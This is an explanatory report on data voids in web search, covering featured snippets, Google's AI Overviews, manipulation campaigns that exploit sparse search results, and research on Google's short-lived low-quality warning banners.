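# Data voids, featured snippets and what they predict for generative search answers

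## How do links, featured snippets and generated answers reach the page?

A web search engine matches a typed query against its stored record of the web and returns a results page. For most of the history of web search, that page was mainly a ranked list of links, and the searcher decided which to open and which to believe. Google, the most widely used engine, later began to copy a passage from one web page into a box above the links, called a featured snippet. In May 2024 it launched AI Overviews across the United States. These are short answers that a language model (a program that produces text after training on very large amounts of it) writes from several web pages. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT now search the web and answer in a similar way.

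Researchers studied how search misleads people long before language models wrote any of the answers. They found queries with almost no good pages to return (data voids), results that people had rigged for money or politics, and featured snippets that put a wrong answer in the most prominent spot on the page. Generated answers share most of their underlying systems with links and featured snippets, and how far the earlier findings apply to them depends on this overlap.

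### From the web to a ranked list

When someone searches for "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", Google has already done most of the work needed to respond. Its *In-Depth Guide to How Google Search Works* divides the process into crawling, indexing and serving. The example query comes from *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search*, Google's guide for website owners.

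Google first crawls the web, using a program called Googlebot to download pages. The web has no central register, so Googlebot finds new pages by following links from pages it already has or from lists that site owners submit. It skips pages that their owners have blocked and pages behind a login. Google then indexes the pages it has crawled. It analyzes each page's text, images and markup, and may store the results in its index, a very large database. It also groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent the group. Only the last stage, serving, happens when someone searches. Google's systems search the index for pages that match the query and rank them by estimated relevance and quality, using hundreds of factors that can include the searcher's location, language and device. Google does not sell places in this ranking, which is separate from its advertisements.

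Pages drop out at every stage. A university's leaflet on lawn weeds might be the best source on the subject and still never appear, because Googlebot could not reach it or Google chose not to index it. Google groups similar pages, which keeps one text from filling the results under ten addresses but probably does little about ten pages that repeat the same mistake in different words.

The searcher then gets a list of titles and addresses, each with a line or two of description. At this point Google has ranked the pages without making any statement about weeds. The searcher can see that the pages come from a herbicide manufacturer, a gardening magazine and a university, and that these sources may disagree.

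### One passage from one page

For a featured snippet, Google's systems also identify a page that is likely to contain an answer, extract the passage and place it in a box above the ordinary results, with a link to the source. Strzelecki and Rutecka (2019), in *Featured Snippets Results in Google Web Search*, examined 163,412 Polish search terms that produced such a box. About 70% of the boxes held a paragraph, 28% a list and 1.5% a table. The weed query would probably get a numbered list of steps.

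Google's choice of source for a snippet depends heavily on the ranking. In the Polish data, 49% of snippets came from the first-ranked result, another 19% from the second, and nearly all from the first ten. Wikipedia supplied about 30%. In about half the cases, the snippet box placed a page above at least one that Google had ranked higher. Strzelecki and Rutecka thought the high rank of the sources made it very likely that the answers were correct, but they did not check any answers. A high rank is evidence about a page but does not establish that a particular passage answers a particular question, and snippets turned out to be weakest on that point.

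Accounts differ on when Google launched featured snippets. Google has given the date as January 2014, while Strzelecki and Rutecka say it introduced them in 2016 and brought them to Poland in April of that year.

### One text from several pages

Google's guide for website owners describes two techniques for generating answers. The first is retrieval-augmented generation, also known as grounding, in which the ranking systems fetch pages from the index and the language model writes a response from their contents. Any system that works this way, whether on a results page or in a chatbot, is a retrieval-grounded system. The second technique is query fan-out, in which the model produces a set of related queries and runs them at the same time. For the weedy lawn, Google's examples are a search for the best herbicides, another on preventing weeds, and a third worded "remove weeds without chemicals".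 The answer may therefore draw on results for the searcher's own query and three others the searcher never sees. Nikola Todorovic, a director in Google's search division, described the same sequence in a podcast that Search Engine Journal summarized: split the query, retrieve results for each part, and combine them into one answer.

The model is a customized version of Gemini, Google's family of language models. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), it works with the ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. The newest documentation keeps that design. *Google’s New Documentation Reveals How AI Search Selects and Ranks Web Pages* (Petrarca, 2026) lists four stages, and the first is still retrieving search results.

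A page can appear in a generated answer only if Google has indexed it and could show it in ordinary results with a snippet. Somewhat fewer pages are eligible for generated answers than for links, because website owners can now keep their sites out of Google's generative features. EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026) reported that this option became available worldwide by the end of August 2026. If careful publishers opt out more than careless ones, generated answers will draw on worse material than the links beneath them. Nobody seems to have measured this yet.

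However, AI Overviews often cite pages that the searcher doesn't see in the results below. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries through Google in March and April 2026 and recorded each overview along with the first page of results. Of the domains that the overviews cited, 29.8% did not appear on that first page. They take this as a sign that Google uses a different mechanism to select sources for overviews than to rank results. Fan-out alone could explain at least part of the gap, because a page that ranks well for "remove weeds without chemicals" may not rank well for the original question. Google has promised that overviews show only information that "top web results" back up. That could still be true if fan-out explains the gap, but the promise doesn't specify which query the results are top for.

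Google said in an earlier version of its guide that its models identify more supporting pages while they are generating the response, so retrieval continues after writing begins. A link beside a sentence may therefore lead to a page that supports the sentence rather than the page it came from. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, reported in late November on a new Google document, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which covers how the company picks links, how it checks responses and links for accuracy, and what a site owner can do about a misattribution.

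Many queries get no overview. Google says it shows one where it adds something to ordinary results and where the company has high confidence in the quality of the response. It says it holds back on highly sensitive or dangerous topics and sometimes on breaking news. Xu and colleagues found an overview on 13.7% of their queries. Questions, such as "how do I get rid of lawn weeds", produced one 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other queries, such as "lawn weeds". The overall rate could well be higher for everyday searches, because the study used trending queries, which lean toward current events, where Google says overviews may not appear.

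### How many people see generated answers

Google reported more than 1 billion people using AI Overviews in March 2025 and more than 2 billion that July. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026 and AI Mode had more than 1 billion. AI Mode is a conversational version of the search page that takes follow-up questions, and it began as an opt-in experiment in March 2025. The two audiences cannot be added together because Google has not disclosed how much they overlap. By July 2026 Google had joined the two features into what Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, described as one search experience. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT in September 2026, according to EconoTimes, but that number covers every use of the chatbot, not only web searches.

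These are counts of people who encountered a feature, and they do not show how many read the text or acted on it. Most people who see AI Overviews never asked for them, unlike people who use a chatbot. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says that users cannot turn the feature off, though after a search they can select a "Web" filter that leaves only links. It also says that overviews "can and will make mistakes".

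### Where an error can enter

In a May 2024 blog post about the first embarrassing AI Overviews, Google named three usual causes of a wrong answer: the system misinterprets the query, it misinterprets the language of a web page, or the web has little good information on the subject. The list is reasonable, but it leaves out what happens after the text is finished, which matters just as much to a reader. Following the lawn query from start to finish shows five points where an error can enter.

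Links, featured snippets and generated answers all depend first on what exists on the web. If the only pages about a particular weed come from a company that sells a treatment for it, all three will start from that company's account, because later steps in the process can't supply pages that don't exist, however well they work.

Retrieval comes next. Good pages may exist but fail to surface because Googlebot never fetched them, they rank too low, or the system interpreted the query differently than the searcher intended. Each additional query from fan-out may retrieve weak pages, including some from a data void that the searcher would never have found alone, but it may also reach a well-covered neighboring topic and escape a void that the original wording led into.

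Then a system extracts or writes the text. A snippet can mislead by leaving out context. For example, a herbicide dose that a page gives for gravel paths can appear as the dose for lawns. But the snippet still uses the page's own words, and readers can click through to see the context. A generated answer can also leave out context, and it can contain statements that no source makes. Xu and colleagues could not find support in the cited pages for about one claim in nine.

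A generated answer can also give bad advice even when its sources support every claim. Suppose one page recommends applying a pre-emergent herbicide, which stops seeds from sprouting, in early spring, and another recommends sowing grass at the same time. Either plan can work alone, but if an answer lists both as steps, a reader who follows it will waste the grass seed, because the herbicide stops that from sprouting too. A ranked list or a snippet could not produce this mistake, although a reader who opened both pages might make it unaided.

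Fourth, display affects how readers interpret an answer. Google shortens long overviews by default, so Xu and colleagues' crawler had to click a "Show more" button to capture the whole text. If the warning about grass seed falls below the cut, the visible part is misleading even though the full answer is sound. A box at the top of the page also looks like the search engine's own answer rather than one of several candidates.

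The last stage is reading, where accurate text that informs one person can mislead another. A reader may take "kills broadleaf weeds" to mean "safe for my clover lawn", or stop at the box and miss the result below it that would have corrected the misunderstanding.

The right repair depends on which of these points is at fault. A better language model may combine sources more carefully, but it cannot supply a page that nobody has written, and better ranking does not reveal a caveat that the display hides. Errors also carry over from one stage to the next, so a poor page picked up at retrieval becomes a confident sentence in the generated answer unless something stops it, such as a system that withholds the answer or a reader who opens a second link.

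### What each format takes out of view

To catch such errors, readers most need to see where sources disagree, and the three formats handle that disagreement very differently. A ranked list leaves it mostly visible. Each page's title or address often shows its slant, but readers have to compare the pages themselves.

A featured snippet pushes competing results down the page. The herbicide company's five steps fill the box, while the university's advice to test the soil first sits underneath, where it looks like further reading on a settled question. When a voice assistant reads the snippet aloud, a use Strzelecki and Rutecka noted, the listener doesn't hear the other results at all. But the snippet still comes from one publisher, and the reader or listener can discount a company's advice about its own product.

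A generated answer can also hide the differences between sources. It merges the company, the magazine and the university into one even-toned paragraph, so a reader cannot easily tell which advice they all share and which comes from the company with something to sell. It is also not obvious how much the wording of the query shaped the answer. Google acknowledges that AI Mode may respond differently to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?", and that if most of the web leans one way, the response may too. It adds, fairly, that ordinary search has the same tendency, but a list of ten titles praising iguanas at least looks like the separate opinions of ten people.

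A generated answer can describe disagreement among its sources and attribute each view, whereas a featured snippet, copied from a single page, does so only if the copied passage does. A generated answer can also link to more pages than a snippet, including pages that the searcher's own query would not have reached. But it can equally omit the disagreement without any sign that it exists.

Comparing a given failure across the old formats and the new one can therefore give four results. The failure carries over if generated answers produce it by the same route and to about the same degree. It grows if they make it more frequent, more convincing or harder to notice, and shrinks if they do the opposite. It is new if links and snippets had no equivalent, as with the herbicide and the grass seed. The rate of a failure can fall while the total rises. If generated answers were wrong half as often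 as snippets but appeared on three times as many searches, people would see 50% more wrong answers.

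## What is a data void, and how is it exploited?

A data void is a query for which few or no relevant, reliable pages exist, so weak or planted pages can fill the results. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term. In 2016 he and danah boyd, a researcher at Microsoft and the institute Data & Society, noticed conspiracy theorists, supplement sellers and hate groups trying to capture search terms that few people used, as boyd recalled in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024).

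*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) places search queries on a scale. It runs from "basketball", which has a practically endless supply of pages, to a random string of letters, which returns nothing and so can't mislead anyone. Problems arise with queries in between, which return something but not much. The paper's example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. In early 2018, Bing and Google each reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page held mostly entries that weather, directory and land-sale sites generate automatically for every town in the country. So few people searched for it on Bing that February that Golebiewski and boyd suspected the queries were their own.

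Nothing in those results was false, but anyone could easily have reached the first page by building a website around the town's name and doing a little search engine optimization (adjusting pages so that they rank higher). They could then have prompted people to search for the town by mentioning it on talk radio, or by editing a Wikipedia biography to say that its subject came from Harrold-Oklaunion. Exploiting a data void therefore requires both pages that rank for a query and people who search for it.

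### Why some page always comes first

A search engine ranks pages relative to each other, so a page can come first without being good. Suppose an engine scores pages for quality from 0 to 1. For one query, the best three pages score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. For another, they score 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. The two results pages look alike because the engine shows the order of the scores but not the scores themselves, so the searcher can't tell from the ranking that the second set is much worse. Norocel and Lewandowski (2023) make the same point in *Google, data voids, and the dynamics of the politics of exclusion*, where they write that Google ranks whatever there is when little content matches a query.

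A search engine that gives weight to quality can still rank a poor page first, because it must also weigh how well each page matches the words of the query. For example, a herbicide company might invent "creeping turf syndrome" as a name for ordinary lawn weeds. When someone searches for that phrase, the company's page might score 1.0 for match and 0.2 for quality, while a university's excellent page on the same weeds, which never uses the phrase, might score 0.1 for match and 0.9 for quality. An engine that multiplies the two scores would give the company's page 0.20 and the university's 0.09. Real engines combine far more signals, but they may still rank a poor page above a good one because it uses the searcher's words.

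One remedy is for the engine to hide any result that scores below a set minimum. A minimum of 0.5 would leave the second query above with no results. It would also hide the thin but accurate pages about Harrold-Oklaunion, and perhaps the one hobbyist's page that identifies a rare weed. According to boyd, however, engines of the time never reported that there was too little information and "were designed to try to return something, anything."

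Search engines also had less data for ranking results for rare queries, since few people had searched for them before and clicked on results. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) recounts a 2004 contest that comes close to an experiment on this. A company offered an iPod mini and a monitor to whoever could top Google's results for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that appeared nowhere on the web. Optimization specialists flooded the web with the phrase, but Anil Dash, a blogger, won by writing one post and asking his readers to link to it. His post still ranked first fifteen years later. No page could be the right answer to a meaningless phrase, so the contest mostly measured who could gather links. Many bloggers were pleased that an established writer had beaten the specialists, though a conspiracy theorist with loyal readers could presumably have won the same way.

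### Five kinds of void

The 2018 report described three types of void. Golebiewski and boyd's expanded *Data Voids* (2019) listed five: breaking news, strategic new terms, outdated terms, fragmented concepts and problematic queries. They differ mainly in why good pages are missing.

Breaking news can create a data void because reporters have not yet written the stories people are searching for. Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, Texas, before a gunman attacked a Baptist church there in November 2017. Within hours, people coordinating on web forums were posting on Twitter and Reddit to tie the town, and then the gunman's name, to "Antifa", a label for militant anti-fascists. They chose those sites because search engines drew on them when nothing better was available. They also used fake accounts to ask journalists leading questions. Newsweek noticed the campaign and ran the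 headline "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media". Search results cut the headline off after "Murders", so Newsweek appeared to be reporting the rumor it had meant to expose.

This sort of void closes quickly and may never be completely empty. *Filling the Data Void* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) compares the timing of searches with the timing of news coverage for several such events. The Washington Post and FactCheck.org corrected the Antifa story only after interest in Sutherland Springs had died down, but the San Antonio Express and a few blogs had covered the rumor much sooner. The paper concludes that early searchers meet a mixture of good information and garbage. The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody outside the search companies has a record of the results people saw in those hours.

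Strategic new terms take longer to prepare. Manipulators choose a phrase, build up pages around it and then try to spread it widely. A "crisis actor" was once someone who played a victim in an emergency drill. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, conspiracy theorists applied the term to real victims, claiming that the attack was staged. For about six years, few people searched for the term and news organizations had little reason to write about it, while videos and posts accumulated. Then, in February 2018, conspiracy theorists called David Hogg, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, a crisis actor, and CNN interviewed him so that he could deny it. News coverage led people to look up the term, and searches surged. Golebiewski and boyd say that nearly every search for it returned conspiratorial material first until debunking videos overtook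 that material.

A data void can form without anyone planning it when writers abandon a term that people still search for. Writers who used "social justice" moved to "racial justice" and "economic justice", but searchers kept typing the old term. Search engines favor recent pages, so anyone who still publishes under an abandoned term gains an advantage, including people who use it only to mock it.

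Fragmented concepts arise when opposed groups use different terms for the same subject. After the 2018 scandal over abuse in the Catholic Church, searches for "Vatican pedophiles" and "Vatican sexual abuse" returned different results. This kind of data void fits the definition poorly, because both queries return plenty of pages. Each searcher misses the other side's pages and sees no sign that they exist.

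Problematic queries contain language that reliable writers avoid. Historians had written extensively about the Holocaust, but seldom under the question "did the Holocaust happen?", because they do not treat it as an open question. Deniers present it as one, so people who typed those words found their sites. International Business Times' *Google Rethinking Search Queries After 'Did Holocaust Happen' Results Feature Denial Sites* quotes a Google spokesman's reply: "Search is a reflection of the content that exists on the web." That was a poor defense in this case, because the web contained overwhelming evidence for the Holocaust. The search engine had matched the wording of the question instead of its subject.

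Golebiewski and boyd thought search engines could handle problematic queries and outdated terms much more easily than strategic terms or breaking news. That seems right, since an engine can connect an old or loaded phrase to good existing pages, but there may be no good pages about a breaking story in its first hours.

### "Do your own research"

Planted pages can mislead only people who type the query, and the sociologist Francesca Tripodi studied how people come to type such queries. In 2017 she joined the meetings of two Republican groups in Virginia, a women's club and a college club, and interviewed their members. She reports in *Searching for Alternative Facts* that they distrusted mainstream news and checked it by doing "their own research", and that everyone she asked to explain this began with a Google query. A woman she calls Phoebe read the first three to five results because she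 thought those were the most clicked. Silas, a student, said he would remember the first information he saw and assume it was true.

These readers compared news reports with the original speeches and documents line by line, as they had learned to do in Bible study. They rarely scrutinized the search engine as closely, and their respect for exact wording made them more vulnerable to data voids because they typed phrases just as they had heard them.

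Tripodi tried this herself. In January 2018, during the dispute over football players who knelt for the national anthem, she searched for "NFL ratings down" and got headlines about falling audiences, while "NFL ratings up" returned headlines saying that fans still supported the league. While volunteering at a campaign phone bank, she read from a script accusing Ralph Northam, the Democratic candidate for governor, of approving $1.4 million for a fake Chinese company. When she asked what to send voters who doubted this, the organizer told her they could "Google it!" A search for "Northam Fake Chinese Company" turned up a FactCheck.org page on what an advertisement making the accusation had left out. When she added the advertisement's figure, "1.4 million", to the search, the results leaned Republican.

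Tripodi ran these searches on single dates with her own search history, so they illustrate the effect without measuring it. The interviews are better evidence of how people reason about what they find. Sarah, a business owner, told Tripodi that her searches rarely turned up other points of view, and she took this as confirmation that she was right. That inference is reasonable if the engine has a full range of material to search, but in a data void, the manipulator picked the phrase because replies were missing.

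Some people deliberately give others a phrase to search for. *Identifying Search Directives on Social Media* (Robertson, Dunphy and colleagues, 2023) defines a search directive as content that could prompt someone to search online. Its roughly 1,500 examples come from four social media sites. Some link to a page of search results, while others give the search terms in text or in an image. One post told readers to do their research by looking up "dangers of 5G" on DuckDuckGo.

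Someone who posts an instruction to search for particular words may have checked beforehand what the words bring up, or may have written the pages. A reader who follows the instruction and opens a result near the top finds an alarming article. It seems to come from a search engine with no stake in the matter, and to be the reader's own discovery. If a stranger had sent a link to the same article, the reader might have asked who the stranger was. Robertson and colleagues compare this to the "IKEA effect", people's tendency to overvalue furniture they have assembled themselves. The tactic also evades moderation, because the post contains no link for a social media site to block.

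The person posting a query can control its results even more closely by adding a search command. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, found people sharing queries such as "covid vaccine detox site:naturalnews.com". The "site:" command restricts results to one domain, here one with a quality score of zero on the scale they used. A reader who doesn't know the command sees what looks like an ordinary results page on which every source agrees. The query in effect creates a data void on a subject that has thousands of good pages.

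Many search directives are harmless, such as the US president telling people in January 2022 to Google "COVID test near me". The definition covers anything that could prompt a search, whether or not it leads to one, so the research shows that people use the tactic but not how often it changes anyone's mind.

People also search without being told to. *Bridging Social Media and Search Engines* (Williams, Carragher and Carley, 2024) describes how a conspiracy theorist claimed on Twitter, on the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, that the real targets were American-funded "biolabs". The website InfoWars promoted the claim within hours, and Google searches for "Ukraine biolabs" spiked over the following days. The paper calls terms for which unreliable sites rank highly "dredge words". Only about 2% of 421,000 tweets containing dredge words linked to the unreliable site that ranked for the term,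 but curious readers of the other tweets could still reach it by searching for the term on Google.

People often exploit data voids for money. *Disinformation optimised*, a study of 29 junk news domains between 2016 and 2019, found that some of the sites' highest placements on Google came from carefully chosen keyword combinations that filled data voids. The sites' operators wanted clicks, which made the sites more valuable.

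Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015, wrote in a manifesto that a Wikipedia article on the killing of Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager, had prompted him to search Google for "black on white crime". The first site in the results belonged to a white supremacist group. Golebiewski and boyd say that nobody outside white supremacist circles made websites using that phrase at the time. News coverage after the murders added other pages to the results, and white nationalists then shifted to a new phrase.

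However, a killer's account of his own radicalization is weak evidence about its cause. In her 2024 essay, boyd warns against assuming that exposure to content alone produces extremists, and says that manipulators targeted lonely people looking for a community. The communication researcher Sedona Chinn found that people who favored the phrase "doing your own research" were more likely to distrust scientists and to believe misinformation about COVID-19, as Barncard (2023) reported for the University of Wisconsin–Madison. But this survey research doesn't show whether searching misled them or they searched because they already distrusted scientists.

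### Who decides that a page is bad?

Researchers disagree on whether the definition of a data void should include queries that return bad pages. *Data Void Exploits* defines a void only as a lack of relevant information and states that many voids have no consequences. Media Manipulation Casebook's *Data void* includes queries that return "low-quality, or manipulative information". Golebiewski and boyd's original definition covers data that is limited, nonexistent or "deeply problematic".

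Unlike counting pages, calling them problematic requires a judgment. Golebiewski and boyd (2019) explain "problematic" with a list that includes conspiratorial, extremist, graphic and illicit content. Conspiracy theories are usually false, but a graphic photograph may be accurate, so the list mixes pages that deceive people with pages that upset or endanger them. Robertson, Williams and colleagues avoid making their own judgments by using published quality scores for whole domains. These scores make large studies possible, but the results then depend on the raters' judgments, and a sound article on a bad site receives the site's score.

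Asking only whether the results include a reliable page that answers the query avoids much of the difficulty. The answer is clear for "did the Holocaust happen?" but less clear for "NFL ratings down", because the headlines may all have been true and still have left out important context.

### Is the void in the web, the query or the ranking?

The best evidence on where data voids occur comes from a study by Norocel and Lewandowski. In June 2021, they combined nine German and nine Swedish terms about migration with the names of 2,055 German and 290 Swedish municipalities, and collected up to 30 Google results for each of the 21,105 queries. The terms ranged from neutral ones, such as the German for "refugee crisis", to words coined by the extreme right, such as "Krimigranten", which combines "crime" and "migrants".

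The results depended partly on what was available on the web. Results for the neutral German terms came from more than 150,000 different sources, while those for the extreme-right coinages came from fewer than 6,000. A single extreme-right news site, pi-news.net, supplied 10% of all the German results for the coinages. The wording of the query also mattered, since the town and subject stayed the same while the vocabulary changed. Ranking may have contributed too. Blog hosts and social networks appeared high up for every type of term, and Norocel and Lewandowski suspect that Google ranked posts higher because their hosts were popular, regardless of what the posts said.

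Their method exaggerates the danger in one respect, because they could not tell whether anyone ever searches for "Krimigranten" plus the name of a small town. They added the towns because searches without them turned up little. They also classified websites without reading the individual pages. Encouragingly, reliable organizations that wrote about the German coinages did appear in the results. A state government's site and a research center that studies the extreme right were both among the top ten sources for those terms.

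A data void is best understood as a mismatch between a query and the pages available for it. If a good page exists but the engine ranks it fortieth, the problem is the ranking, and there is strictly no void. Searchers can't tell the difference, because they rarely look that far down the results. Fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the second page.

### Is "security vulnerability" the right name?

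Golebiewski and boyd call data voids "a security vulnerability" that people must manage because nobody can solve it permanently. Like most software flaws, most voids are accidents and do no harm until somebody finds them. But voids are harder to repair. A software company can patch its own code, while a search engine doesn't write the pages it ranks, so when it removes a bad page from a void, another can take its place.

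Treating data voids as a security problem also draws attention to attackers, but some voids have none. The 2018 report included image searches for "CEO", which returned rows of white men because of who held the job, how stock-photo agencies labeled their pictures and which pictures people clicked. Nobody planned this result, and it doesn't clearly fit any of the five types of data void described in 2019.

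Golebiewski and boyd hold that voids generally do no harm until something prompts people to search. EC and colleagues object that "crisis actor" may have done the most damage in the six years before searches surged, when the few people who looked it up found no correction and formed a community around the idea. They also doubt that missing data explains enough, because conspiracy theories persist on subjects with plenty of good pages. They argue that trust is missing too, and that adding pages does not create it.

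By 2024 boyd was calling the problem "sociotechnical exploitation", meaning that it arises from people, habits, companies and software together, so changing the algorithm cannot fix it. This is more accurate than the security metaphor but harder to act on, and boyd concedes that nobody yet has a satisfying way to assign responsibility. The essay is more useful on the kinds of missing knowledge that a void can hide. Scholars of ignorance distinguish between what nobody knows yet, what people have forgotten and what someone has deliberately obscured, and boyd adds knowledge that exists but not in any public, machine-readable form. A searcher who finds nothing reliable about a rare lawn weed cannot tell whether botanists have never studied it or whether the answer is in a printed leaflet at the county office.

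## How common are data voids, and what have search engines done about them?

Only the search companies know what everyone types, so nobody outside them can count how often people land in a data void. But for about two years, Google put a warning on some results pages that its systems judged to be poor, and a team of researchers counted the warnings. Their count is the best available evidence on how common data voids are. It also shows what happened to the warnings, which were Google's most direct attempt to deal with data voids.

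### Google's three warning banners

Google introduced three banners, each for a different weakness in the results. Search Engine Land's *Google steps up featured snippets with MUM* dates the first notices of this kind to April 2020. The low-relevance banner appears when Google finds little that matches the search, and tells the searcher that there "aren't many great matches". In 2021 Google added a banner for quickly changing results, which appears when a topic is developing fast and few sources have covered it yet. It suggests checking back later. Google's example was a search for "ufo filmed traveling 106 mph".

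The third banner, for low-quality results, is the most relevant to planted pages. In August 2022 Google began to warn people when its systems lacked high confidence in the overall quality of the results, and it gave data voids as the reason. The warning was that some of the results "may not have reliable information on this topic", but Google stressed that this did not mean any particular result was poor. The results still appeared below the banner.

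### Counting the banners

In a 2025 study, Robertson and colleagues measured how often the banners appeared. They needed many queries that might lead into data voids but didn't want to pick the subjects themselves, so they used search directives. They collected social media posts from 2006 to 2023 that linked to results on any of 25 search engines, and extracted 1.4 million different queries from the links. They ran every query on Google three times, about five months apart, from the same location, and saved the first page of results.

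| Banner | October 2023 | March 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low relevance | 14,121 (0.98%) | 13,406 (0.93%) | 18,593 (1.29%) |
| Low quality | 301 (0.021%) | 221 (0.015%) | 0 |
| Changing quickly | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Any banner | 14,424 (1.00%) | 13,629 (0.95%) | 18,603 (1.29%) |

About 1% of the queries produced a banner, nearly always the low-relevance one. That banner appeared mostly on long queries, which are hard to match whatever their subject, so it is a poor indicator of whether anyone is being misled. It became more common in September because of a new version that told searchers their search matched no documents.

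Low-quality banners were far rarer. They tended to appear when the results included websites with low quality scores and when the query contained a term associated with conspiracy theories. Of the 301 in October, 141 seem to stem from a single campaign, the "Children's Immortality Project", based on the belief that children die only because adults teach them about death. Its creator believed that Google was censoring him, and the researchers found hundreds of interlinked, keyword-heavy websites promoting his message. Without those queries, the October rate would have been about 0.011%, slightly more than half the actual rate.

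### How many voids had no banner?

Robertson and colleagues estimated the number of unmarked voids in two ways. The simpler way used published quality scores for websites, which run from 0 to 1. With a low-quality void defined as any results page whose sites average 0.5 or less, 0.83% of the queries led to one in October 2023, 0.72% in March 2024 and 0.63% in September 2024. The October figure is about 40 times the share of queries that got a low-quality banner.

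For the second estimate, the researchers trained a classifier on the 301 queries with banners and 903 others chosen at random. The classifier was a graph neural network, a program that learns from connections, here between queries and the websites they return. It therefore tends to classify two queries the same way if they lead to the same sites. With at least 90% confidence, it flagged 1.16%, 0.44% and 0.72% of results pages in the three waves. In the first two waves, that was 58 and 29 times as many pages as Google had marked.

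The classifier did much better than chance. Between October and March, 74 queries gained a low-quality banner, and 39 of them were among its 10,000 most confident predictions. A random sample of 10,000 queries would probably have contained at most one.

The multiples of 29 and 58 are less reliable than they look, however. In testing, where a quarter of the queries had banners, the classifier caught 78% of the queries with banners, and 92% of the queries it flagged had one. These figures imply that it also flagged about 2% of the queries without a banner. Two percent of 1.4 million is 28,000, which is more than the whole estimate. Some of those would be real voids that Google had missed, which the researchers were looking for, and the 90% cutoff must remove many of the mistakes. But people checked only the classifier's top 20 predictions, and 15 of those concerned the Children's Immortality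 Project. The best evidence that the true rate is near 1% of these queries is that the simpler method gives a similar answer.

### From shared queries to ordinary searches

Robertson and colleagues also estimated that people encounter data voids 38.5 million times a day, by multiplying an average rate of 0.77% by an assumed 5 billion daily Google searches. This estimate is hard to use because, as they acknowledge, their queries don't represent what people search for. Their sample counts each query once, while people search for "weather" far more often than for "vril lizards droning process", a query about mythical parasites. If voids are concentrated among rare queries, as the definition suggests, they make up a smaller share of searches than of distinct queries.

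The researchers suggest that their rates may instead be a lower bound, because only 0.11% of the queries contained a conspiracy term from their lists and other search engines may do worse than Google. The guess about other engines is reasonable, but it doesn't solve the weighting problem.

Many people do type at least some of the suspect queries into search engines. Microsoft has released 10.4 million queries that many people typed into Bing around January 2020, and about 155,000 of the shared queries are among them. The classifier flagged 1,972 of these, or 1.3%, including "facebook illuminati" and "black groups that hate whites".

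The sample can't show what readers saw when they followed a link in, say, 2012, because the researchers ran the query more than a decade later. Voids around breaking news had mostly closed by then, which probably explains why the "changing quickly" banner appeared only 14 times. The queries were mostly in English, and the study left out search directives that people posted as plain text or images.

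### A warning that came and went

In June 2024 Robertson and colleagues took the 301 queries from October and reran them 73 times, about every four and a half hours. Five returned no results. Of the rest, 40 always got the low-quality banner, 166 never did, and 90 sometimes did. On average, about 3% of the queries with a banner had lost it by the next run.

Changes in the search results explain part of this. The queries that always had a banner also had the most stable results. Google never disclosed its rule, but a simple cutoff would produce a similar pattern. Suppose the system averaged the quality of ten results and showed a banner below 0.50. If a result scoring 0.5 replaced one scoring 0.2, a page averaging 0.48 would rise to 0.51 and lose its banner. A page averaging 0.30 would keep its banner through many such changes.

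That can't be the full explanation, though. The researchers saw a banner when they searched for "vril lizard" in quotation marks but not when they left the marks out, although the results were similar. A day later, the quoted search had no banner either. They also looked for individual pages that might trigger the warning, but found one that fit for only 25 of the 90 unstable queries. A searcher might see a warning on poor results in the morning and none on the same results by the afternoon.

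People could also avoid the banner by restricting a search to one website with the "site:" command. About 1.5% of the queries contained a command of this sort, and none drew a low-quality banner. At the October rate, that many queries would have produced only four or five banners, so their absence alone is weak evidence that the command prevents them. The stronger evidence is that even queries restricted to sites with the lowest possible scores, such as naturalnews.com, drew none.

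Google may have left this gap on purpose. It has said that it respects the choice of users who seek out material its systems rate poorly. That makes sense when people write their own queries, but less sense when they click on a search link that a stranger prepared. Robertson and colleagues suggest another reason. The banner said only that "some" results might be unreliable, and if every result came from one website, everyone would know which site Google meant. DuckDuckGo tells searchers when a filter limits their results to one website, and Google could do the same without judging the site.

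### The end of the low-quality banner

The researchers discovered by accident that the banner was gone. In August 2024 they were testing how easily the warning disappeared when they altered the 301 queries with plurals, typing errors and quotation marks. None of the altered queries produced it. They got the same result on computers in different parts of the United States, and the September wave confirmed it. Williams (2025) noted in *The Quiet Disappearance of Google's Low Quality Content Advisory Banners* that Google had made no announcement.

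The banner's disappearance coincided with a broad change to Google's ranking. Google's *What to know about our August 2024 core update* (2024) described the update's aim as showing more content that people find useful and less that seems written only to rank well. When Platformer asked about the banner in early 2025 for *Google gives up on data voids*, Google confirmed that it had switched the banner off. A spokesman said that after an improvement to ranking, the banner appeared very rarely and was "triggering false positives at a high rate". Google wouldn't say what the improvement was. It pointed people to "About this result", a panel that describes a source when someone clicks the three dots beside a link.

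Robertson and colleagues doubt that better results had made the banner unnecessary. The average quality score across all their queries rose only from 0.783 to 0.792. Among queries that had a banner in both of the first two waves, the average fell from 0.627 to 0.619 after the banner disappeared. They also found that the low-relevance banner had not replaced the missing one.

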